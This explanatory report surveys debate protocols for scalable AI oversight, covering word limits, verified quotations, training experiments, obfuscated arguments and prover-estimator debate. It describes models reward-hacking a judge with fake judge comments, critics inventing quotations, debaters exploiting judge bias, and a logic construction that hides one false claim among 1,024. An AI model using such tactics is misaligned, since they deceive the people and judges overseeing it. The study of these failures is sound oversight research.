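Much of this evidence comes from the suppliers, who had an interest in getting rid of the rules. Scottish Power said it could not spare one of its four permitted tariffs to try out a new idea on a small scale. But First Utility, a newer company, said the rule had not held back innovation, since a supplier could replace three of its four tariffs whenever it liked. Still, the withdrawals are on record, and the CMA concluded that some customers were probably paying more as a result.

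### Extra tariffs under other brands

A *white label* is a brand that sells another company's energy, such as Sainsbury's Energy, which British Gas supplied. Ofgem exempted white labels that already existed in March 2013, so British Gas could sell four tariffs under its own name and four more under the Sainsbury's name. From October 2015, new brands could also have four tariffs each, with no limit on the number of brands.

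This exemption also weakened one of the disclosure rules. A supplier had to tell its customers about its cheapest tariff, but at first it could leave out tariffs it sold through a partner. EDF Energy told the CMA that suppliers with white labels could therefore offer cheap deals to new customers without showing them to existing ones. Ofgem closed this gap in October 2015 by requiring suppliers to include their partners' tariffs when telling customers about the cheapest overall deal.

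Suppliers could also offer any number of fixed-term tariffs through *collective switching*, in which an independent organiser negotiates a deal for a large group of customers. Both exemptions are examples of displacement, since they allowed offers outside the four-tariff limit. But Ofgem created them deliberately, and collective switching may have helped customers who would not have compared tariffs on their own.

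The rules restricted some useful competition. Price comparison websites could no longer negotiate a special tariff for their own users, because it would count as one of the four tariffs each supplier was allowed. Many suppliers also stopped working with cashback websites, which pass on part of their commission to customers, because they were unsure whether the rules allowed it.

Suppliers still competed on price. They could no longer sell variable tariffs at a discount, but they offered fixed-term deals that were often much cheaper than their standard tariffs. The CMA thought the overall effect on price competition was unclear and that it was too early to judge the whole package with confidence.

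### The end of the rule

In 2016 the CMA proposed abolishing the four-tariff rule. Ofgem stopped enforcing it a month later, as it announced in *Changes to our Retail Market Review reforms*. The CMA's final recommendations, listed in *Energy* (2016), also called for ending the ban on complex tariffs and the restrictions on discounts. Ofgem accepted them all that August.

The CMA recommended replacing the detailed limits with a general duty: a supplier designing a tariff should consider how easily customers can compare its value with that of the supplier's other tariffs. Like Willis's proposal to regulate what customers know, this duty states an aim and lets the company decide how to meet it. It is weaker than her proposal because it sets no score that a supplier must reach. It also covers only comparisons among one supplier's own tariffs, so it does little to help customers choose between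 suppliers.

Parliament went further in 2018 and required Ofgem to cap household energy tariffs. A price cap protects people who never compare offers, which the four-tariff rule could not do. But in the model by Heidhues and colleagues, sellers charge as much as a cap on the total price allows, because the cap does not make them compete.

When energy suppliers had to limit the number of tariffs they offered, they chose which to drop, and they dropped those that few people bought. A debate protocol that limited each side to a few subclaims would also let debaters choose what to drop. They would drop the subclaims that did least to persuade the judge, and an honest debater might have to leave out steps needed to support a true answer.

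## Limits on length and verified quotations in debate experiments

Most debate experiments limit how much each debater may write or quote, but not how it argues. These format rules are the easiest to enforce, because software can count words and match quotations without understanding the argument.

### What these rules let a judge check

A word limit ensures that the judge can read the whole debate. Irving and colleagues explained why a short debate might be enough. The full case for an answer is like a tree, in which every claim branches into possible objections and every objection into possible replies. No person could read it all, but a debate follows a single path through it, chosen by the debaters, as in the earlier example about where to go on holiday.

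A turn limit fixes the length of that path, but neither limit makes it easy to follow. A debater can stay within 100 words by citing a theorem the judge has never heard of. A debater can also make an accusation that takes five words to state and 200 to answer.

Quotation rules help when the debaters can see a source that the judge can't. Software compares each quotation with the source and marks whether it matches, so the judge knows which quotations are real. A quotation budget limits how much each side may quote. Without one, a debater could paste in most of the source and leave the judge to search through it.

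A genuine quotation can still mislead. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about a science-fiction story in which an alien ship captures some people. The question is what the ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased. The writer with the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that something is missing from a text, so the judge would have to read the story or trust the other side.

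### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

An earlier experiment by the same group tested quotations and arguments separately. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), professional writers defended right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

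The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. Workers who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they didn't, whereas reading the arguments made no significant difference. The quotations may have helped partly because workers could click on them to see them in context. In most debates with quotations, the judge can't do this because the source is hidden.

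The two-turn experiment added a written reply to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. With quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and they abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. The replies barely changed accuracy, since the same judges had been right 72.8% of the time before reading them.

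Debate did better when the judge could not see the story. In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters who had read a story argued before a judge who hadn't. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters could use certified quotations from them, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. With more skilled debaters, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy.

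Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on similar stories. Software marked which of their quotations matched the text. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%, compared with answering unaided. But the judges needed facts from a story they couldn't see, so a debater could help just by finding the right passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) included problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges were not consistently more accurate on these problems with debate than when they answered unaided.

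These later experiments mainly compared debate with consultancy or no debate. They did not change the word limit or remove the quotation marks while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much either rule contributed. Only the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues come close, because they tested quotations without arguments and then arguments with and without replies.

### Whether replies add anything

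A strict turn limit does no harm if one exchange is enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The two then exchanged arguments, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

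The table compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The score weights the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, then debate) |
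|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in the short and full versions in 94% to 99% of cases. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and most of the benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

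In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A different turn limit would not have fixed either problem. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, though, because they had only five pairs.

Replies helped more in a 2026 experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a research group. It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then selected the statements that the judge rated highest. This imitates training, which also favours winning statements, but takes less compute. When there was no critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply from the proposer raised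 accuracy further.

Replies also helped on logic puzzles but hurt results on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. To test whether the extra text explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment gave proposers without a critic as much extra room to think as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions.

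The two sets of results may be compatible. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on statements that nobody had selected to exploit the judge. Replies may matter more once selection or training has produced solutions that fool the judge.

### Judges with opinions and debaters who can concede

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn and three turns each. The limit was meant to hold human judges' attention. The debates covered obscure scientific and technological subjects, and the researchers recorded each judge's opinion beforehand.

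People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, still not far above guessing. Consultancy did not help them. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting worked better than relying on one judge and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

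Every debate used the same limits, so these results can't show whether 100 words is a good length. The experiment also required each debater to argue in line with one general position on the subject, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise use ambiguous language until both sides were saying much the same thing.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, changed a more basic rule by letting debaters switch answers. Two models look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. If they still disagree at the end, the judge decides a narrower question. On expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% in ordinary debates where neither side could concede.

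This method assumes that both models follow the instruction to look for the truth. A dishonest model could refuse to concede or steer the discussion toward a harmless point. The experiment also had the models cooperate instead of compete, so its results are weak evidence about how a format rule would perform in a contest.

### Training debaters against a judge

Experiments with untrained debaters can't show how debaters would adapt to a rule. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to play both sides of a debate about difficult mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the right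 answers but used them only to measure the results.

When trained without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, much as Mexican pension firms' official index improved while some customers' costs rose.

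With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% with training on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This stability may matter more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

This success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, so having a limit seems to have mattered more than its exact size. This is the best evidence so far that a simple format rule can keep a judge reliable while debaters adapt to it.

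The critic still found other ways to win. Some of its complaints were about steps the solver had skipped, but others were about trivial ambiguities in the question. At 150 words, it became more aggressive and used bold text and emphatic language. In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting it to very short responses. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

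These tactics resemble displacement, since the critic could no longer win by writing more and instead exploited other weaknesses in the judge. Software could catch the invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, but it couldn't tell whether an emphatic objection was fair. The size of the offset is unknown because the trials without a word limit were preliminary.

Letting the solver reply to the critic raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge without a reply. A reply did not help the normal judge. The solver also learned to argue poorly in its replies, using capital letters and accusing the critic of misconduct.

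Wells and colleagues (2026), whose concurrent work Kenton and colleagues discuss, also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, but their results were less encouraging. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh and unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In four-turn debates, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A turn limit therefore gives an advantage to whoever speaks last, unless both sides make final statements at the same time.

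A solver's answers can improve even while the judge gets worse, because training compares the solver's attempts with one another. A correct solution that wins 20% of votes still gets a higher reward than a wrong one that wins 5%. This ranking may be enough if developers only want the trained solver's answers, but the judge's decline is a serious problem if they also rely on its verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or voted too inconsistently, for the critic to learn from it. A word limit can make persuading the judge even harder, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain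 a subtle mistake.

### How little a judge needs to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read, no matter how much the debaters write. They count the bits (0s and 1s) the judge reads from the question and the debate. A problem's *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

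Suppose the answer comes from a calculation with about a million simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other either accepts the calculation or names one step that is wrong. A million is about 2²⁰, so naming a step takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the result of that step and the two values that went into it, and checks whether they fit together. That makes 23 bits in all. In general, for a calculation with s steps,

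bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

A calculation with a billion steps needs only about ten more bits.

The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. Even if the judge's own reasoning would be long, one debater can write it out step by step and the other can point to a mistake. The judge then checks only the disputed step, so the amount the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the question's size. It can't grow much more slowly, because any answer that depends on all n bits of a question requires the judge to read at least log₂(n) bits.

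This result supports limiting how much the judge reads, but not how much debaters write. In the example, the first debater has to write a million results so that the second can point to any of them. Kenton and colleagues similarly give the solver no word limit and the critic just enough room to identify a mistake.

The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the wrong step. A debater with limited computing power can't find it in an obfuscated argument, so the judge doesn't know which 23 bits to read.

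### What a fixed output format costs

A format rule can also make a debater worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic and required it to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, hoping that the judge would find short steps easier to check. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free text and later fell faster. The researchers suggest that following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

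That explanation is uncertain because the rule applied only to the solution the judge saw, and the solver could still reason privately in any form before writing it. The penalties for breaking the format may have interfered with training, or neat steps may have made wrong solutions look more convincing.

The experiment is only partly relevant to debate, because it had no critic to use the numbered steps. A critic could point to step 7 so that the judge wouldn't have to check the rest. This might make up for some loss of accuracy, depending on what the developers need. Suppose that with free text, 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts 10 of the 25 wrong ones. With numbered steps, 72 are right and the judge accepts 6 of the 28 wrong ones. If the judge accepts every right solution in both cases, numbered steps reduce the number of wrong solutions accepted from 10 to 6, but also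 reduce the number of right ones from 75 to 72.

A format rule is likely to do more harm when debaters can't reason in private. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics had to look for mistakes as they wrote. They often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust the critic. A 50-word limit could have cut off some of these critiques before they reached the real flaw.

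## Rules that break an argument into checkable steps

Some format rules make each debater divide its argument into subclaims. The debate then follows one disputed subclaim at a time until it reaches something the judge can decide. These rules are stricter than word limits and quotation checks, which let debaters organise an argument however they like. Barnes and Christiano developed many of the stricter rules in 2020, in the same experiments that led them to identify the problem of obfuscated arguments.

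### The tactics behind each rule

The experiments started from the 2018 protocol, with people debating and judging physics problems. Judges qualified by answering every question on a short reasoning test correctly and getting at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves. When dishonest debaters found a way to mislead the judges, Barnes and Christiano changed the rules.

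In free conversation, a dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. Barnes and Christiano responded with a fixed structure. In each round, the debaters state their claims and object to each other's, and one disputed claim becomes the only subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so changing the subject no longer helps.

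A debater could still mislead the judge with true claims. Suppose it truthfully says that 100 patients took a drug and 90 recovered, but 90 out of 100 patients also recover without the drug. The honest debater has to pick a claim to dispute, and neither is false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer looks better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question instead and explain why the recoveries don't show that the drug works.

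Debaters also changed what they meant. For example, a debater might say that one car is "faster" than another, then claim it meant acceleration when its opponent produces the cars' top speeds. *Cross-examination* prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that later proves convenient. If it contradicts the debater, the opponent can quote it to the judge. People can't be copied, so for human debates Barnes and Christiano suggested questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

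The fixed structure gave debaters a new way to stall. When the protocol chose at random which side would pick the next claim, a dishonest debater could return to the same question on every turn it got, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge understood. Barnes and Christiano began to deduct a small part of a debater's score when it chose the next step. If neither side is willing to accept the deduction, the debate ends.

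They also had to change the scoring, because naming a winner on each claim rewards false confidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look better 98 times out of 100. Under a logarithmic score, it gains about 0.02 points relative to the honest debater each time the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, it gains about 2 points and loses almost 11.

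Finally, debaters could make their answer to one question depend on the answer to another. In the earlier example about RSA-2048, the honest debater could then say that there is a 50% chance the number has no factor below X, and that if it has none below X, it must have one above. This expresses exactly what the honest debater knows, but the judge still can't tell which of the opponent's claims to reject.

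### One false claim among 1,024

The structured rules work when the honest debater knows which claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano give a method in formal logic for making sure the honest debater doesn't know which claim that is.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that both consider equally likely to be true or false. It then makes two claims:

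1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims prove F, so at least one must be false. If A is false, claim 1 is false. Claim 2 is then true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. If A is true, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. So either way exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

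The debater can repeat the trick with a new unsettled statement, B. To defend A, it claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both claims are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true.

After ten levels, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one end point at random finds the flaw about 0.1% of the time, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. The honest debater does no better by choosing a path through the argument, because it has to guess correctly ten times in a row. With ten more levels, there would be over a million end points.

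The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. After several rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make its answer easy to defend. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had studied. In 2025 Barnes was less sure that the method worked for all claims, because debaters may know enough about a subject to rule out some subclaims.

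### Why honest arguments can look the same

An experienced physicist may see the answer to a problem at once because she has solved many like it. To persuade someone without that experience, she has to replace her intuition with a long series of small steps, most of which she never used herself. An honest argument can therefore be as long as an obfuscated one and differ as much from the debater's own reasoning.

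Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments for comparison. Each was less than half complete but already had about 30 claims. The two sides disagreed very little about individual steps, since one was nearly certain and the other was at least 96% confident. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too demanding.

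Small doubts about individual steps add up. If an argument needs all 1,024 of its steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the argument has a 36% chance of being sound. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 90%. A judge who checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong can't tell which of these two arguments they are judging, or whether it is one built to contain a single flaw.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that its opponent's case was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An expert may distrust an approach because it feels messier than others she has tried, and a debater would struggle to prove that messiness to someone who has never tried any.

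### Whether the rules caused the tactic

Barnes and Christiano also saw debaters use obfuscated arguments without the fixed structure, both in one debate where each side explained its case while the other questioned it and in others where the debaters could write whatever they liked. The rules therefore did not create the tactic, but they may have made it more common. A dishonest debater in a free-form debate can also be vague, change the subject or misinterpret its opponent, and Barnes and Christiano were unsure how much obfuscation added to these easier methods. Obfuscation was the main method left once the rules had blocked the easier ones.

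This looks like displacement, with the complexity moving from the debaters' wording to their choice of subclaims. The judges may still have been better off, since building an obfuscated argument takes more skill than giving a vague answer. But Barnes and Christiano don't report error rates with and without each rule, so we don't know how much of the rules' benefit the displacement cancelled.

The structure also made it harder to argue the honest side. The writer of one of the honest physics arguments, about icebergs, expected to lose if the judge ruled on a particular step, because they had not thought carefully enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it. The honest side would have had to reorganise that part of the argument, whereas in a free-form debate it could have explained the point another way.

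### Writing out the whole argument first

Another reader of the 2020 post proposed that, before the debate begins, each side write out its full argument in language the judge can understand. During the debate, each side could quote a short passage from the other's text and say that it was unsupported. If all 1,024 end points of the dishonest argument were already written out and each were simple enough to judge, the honest debater could read them all and name the false one.

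Barnes replied that filing the argument first works only when the debaters can write the whole argument down. The original hope was that a short debate could settle a question even when the full argument was far too long to write. In complexity theory terms, filing the argument first reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which someone can write a proof of reasonable length that a judge can check quickly using random choices. She still thought it was a good suggestion, close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice.

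*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a formal version called doubly-efficient debate. As in the earlier million-step calculation, the judge checks only the step that the two sides dispute. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, the judge might have to decide only whether one study had an obvious flaw. The honest side needs little more computing power than the work itself would take.

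An argument can be hard to break into checkable steps because a model may reach its answer through shortcuts that people can't follow. A version that people could follow might be about as long as all the text the model learned from. Debaters could write out only a short version and expand a step when the other side disputes it, but this makes obfuscation possible again, because a debater can choose steps that neither side is able to check.

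The same post explores a way to test whether a debater can answer the questions it claims to have answered. Suppose Alice says that a large number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges. Bob multiplies two primes, gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks which ranges contain its factors. He knows the answer, so he can show the judge whether Alice can solve problems of this kind.

Bob can't always construct such a test. For some cryptographic puzzles, making a new puzzle with a known solution is as impractical as solving one. The copy might also say it doesn't know, which counts against Alice only if the test is about as hard as her original question. One author commented on the post that they did not know how to define that similarity usefully.

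### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) point out in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function has probably written several bugs, but a reviewer may not be able to find any of them. Their protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out in full, lets the reviewer express doubt about the code without identifying a bug. Alice, the *prover*, supplies the argument, and Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

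A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, when Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims.
4. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
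5. The protocol works out what these estimates imply about the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the new figure differs in the direction she predicted and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
7. In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true. The protocol compares this verdict with Bob's probability.

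For each comparison, Alice's average score is

stake × prediction × (new probability − old probability),

where her prediction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the new probability is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The stakes rise every round, so that an honest Alice can more than recover what she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a change to a program is safe, and Bob gives this a 30% chance. Alice says that 30% is too low and offers three tests, any two of which would show that the change is safe. If Bob gives each test an independent 80% chance of passing, the implied chance of safety is about 90%, and Alice earns about 0.6 times the stake. Bob could instead give each test a 36% chance, which implies roughly his original 30%, but this only delays his loss. Alice then picks one of the tests, the judge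 sees it pass, and she earns 0.64 times a larger stake.

Now suppose Alice's claim is false, and Bob gives it no chance of being true. Alice offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This still implies that the main claim is false, so Alice can't show he is inconsistent. She picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90% is too low. If the judge rules on it next, she gains 0.1 times the stake in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing.

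The same strategy works against the logic construction. Bob's probability for the selected claim would rise from 0% to 50%, then 75%, and reach 99.9% after ten rounds. Each figure is accurate given what he and Alice know. Alice now has to find a mistake in his probabilities, whereas under the older rules Bob lost unless he could find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice can't do well on average, even if she obfuscates, against a Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has. The proof has two practical weaknesses. Its limit on Bob's computing needs includes the factor q·2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice must keep each list of subclaims short. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists without giving a practical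 way to find it, since the procedure it uses needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one.

### Which questions the stability condition excludes

An honest Alice can be sure of a positive score only if she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

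chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ·ε.

The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. The table compares three ways of supporting a conclusion by the chance that one well-chosen random check will find a false subclaim if the conclusion is false.

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ | Chance of finding a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 90 papers must agree, and Alice says that 60 do | 4 | At least 25% |
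| A majority of 99 papers must agree, and Alice says that 50 do | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 100 steps must be right | 100 | At least 1% |

In the first row, the conclusion can be false only if at least 15 of the 60 papers (a quarter) do not really support it. In the other two rows, a single error is enough for the conclusion to be false.

The condition therefore suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence, as many in science and law do. It excludes close votes and long mathematical proofs. Dividing a proof into pairs of steps doesn't help much. Each pair has a ρ of only 2, but the fragility multiplies from level to level, so an argument has to be reasonably short as well as stable. After ten levels, the fragility reaches 2¹⁰, equal to the number of end points in the logic construction.

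When the only available arguments for a claim are unstable, the protocol favours rejecting it, even if both debaters know it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims of this kind from false ones. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean for a computer to check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

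Enough independent evidence can make an argument stable. If three witnesses are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 97% of the time. But if all three repeat the same newspaper story, the figure stays at 90%. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell independent witnesses from ones who share a source. A dishonest debater would have good reason to present three copies of one source as three witnesses.

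The first version of the main theorem contained an important error because it defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.

### Objections from readers

Commenters on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post questioned several of its assumptions. Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. She wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post, because the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that looked the same. A judge who rejects everything suspicious will avoid being fooled but will also reject many true answers.

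Irving agreed. The usefulness of prover-estimator debate therefore depends on how often true answers have short, stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence. As a possible exception, she mentioned a model that learns to translate without ever seeing translated text. It might produce a correct translation without having any argument for it that a person could follow.

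A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would. Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she started with would help keep them equal. If Alice is a much stronger model, the guarantee fails. Obfuscation as Barnes and Christiano define it is therefore only part of the problem, because a better-informed debater can still hide a flaw it knows about.

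Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. Suppose people tend to believe cheerful statements and doubt gloomy ones. Alice can exploit this bias because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one the judge will see. If Bob gives accurate probabilities, he will disagree with the judge and lose points. If he predicts the judge's biased verdicts instead, his estimates may contradict one another, which also loses him points. Irving called this a big issue. He said systematic bias could make the result unsafe even if people could examine every branch of an argument, although some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of error.

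### A small trained version

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full attempt to train models with this protocol. They trained two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The copies debated multiple-choice questions about long texts, and more capable models stood in for the human judge. Training did not produce truthful or reliable reasoning. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that gave the judge no useful information.

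Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may fail to find the honest strategies the theory recommends, and that larger models would not necessarily solve this. Their experiment is weak evidence for the claim about larger models. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. They also trained it to match the stronger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theory Bob tries to beat Alice. The experiment is still a useful warning, because the mathematical guarantee applies only if both sides learn to play well.

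### Letting the opponent reject fragile arguments

In autumn 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of questions. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the argument's fragility, ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. At the end, the judge checks one simple claim.

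Bob now only needs to understand how the subclaims fit together. He no longer has to estimate any probabilities or know which subclaim is false. In the example with 90 papers, he picks one of the 60 that Alice says support her. If her conclusion is false, he has at least a 25% chance of picking one that doesn't support her.

If the argument has d levels, Bob catches a false answer in at least 1 out of ρᵈ debates. With five levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 repeated debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it. This is far less work than checking every end point, since an argument this deep with 90 subclaims at each step has 5.9 billion of them. The protocol saves nothing for the logic construction, where each claim depends on two subclaims, so ρ is 2. After ten levels, Bob's chance is again 1 in 1,024, the same as if he checked one end point at random.

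The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question instead of on average, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for either side, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the best strategy for Bob depends on how Alice plays, which may make training less stable. Li and colleagues did not train any models, so this advantage is still theoretical.

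They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the judge is a black box, so that the protocol can use only its verdicts, reliably finding a flaw takes a number of verdicts roughly proportional to ρᵈ. Choosing subclaims in a better way therefore can't greatly reduce the number of verdicts needed for fragile arguments. Any large reduction would have to come from something else, perhaps knowledge about the judge or limits on what the debaters can work out.

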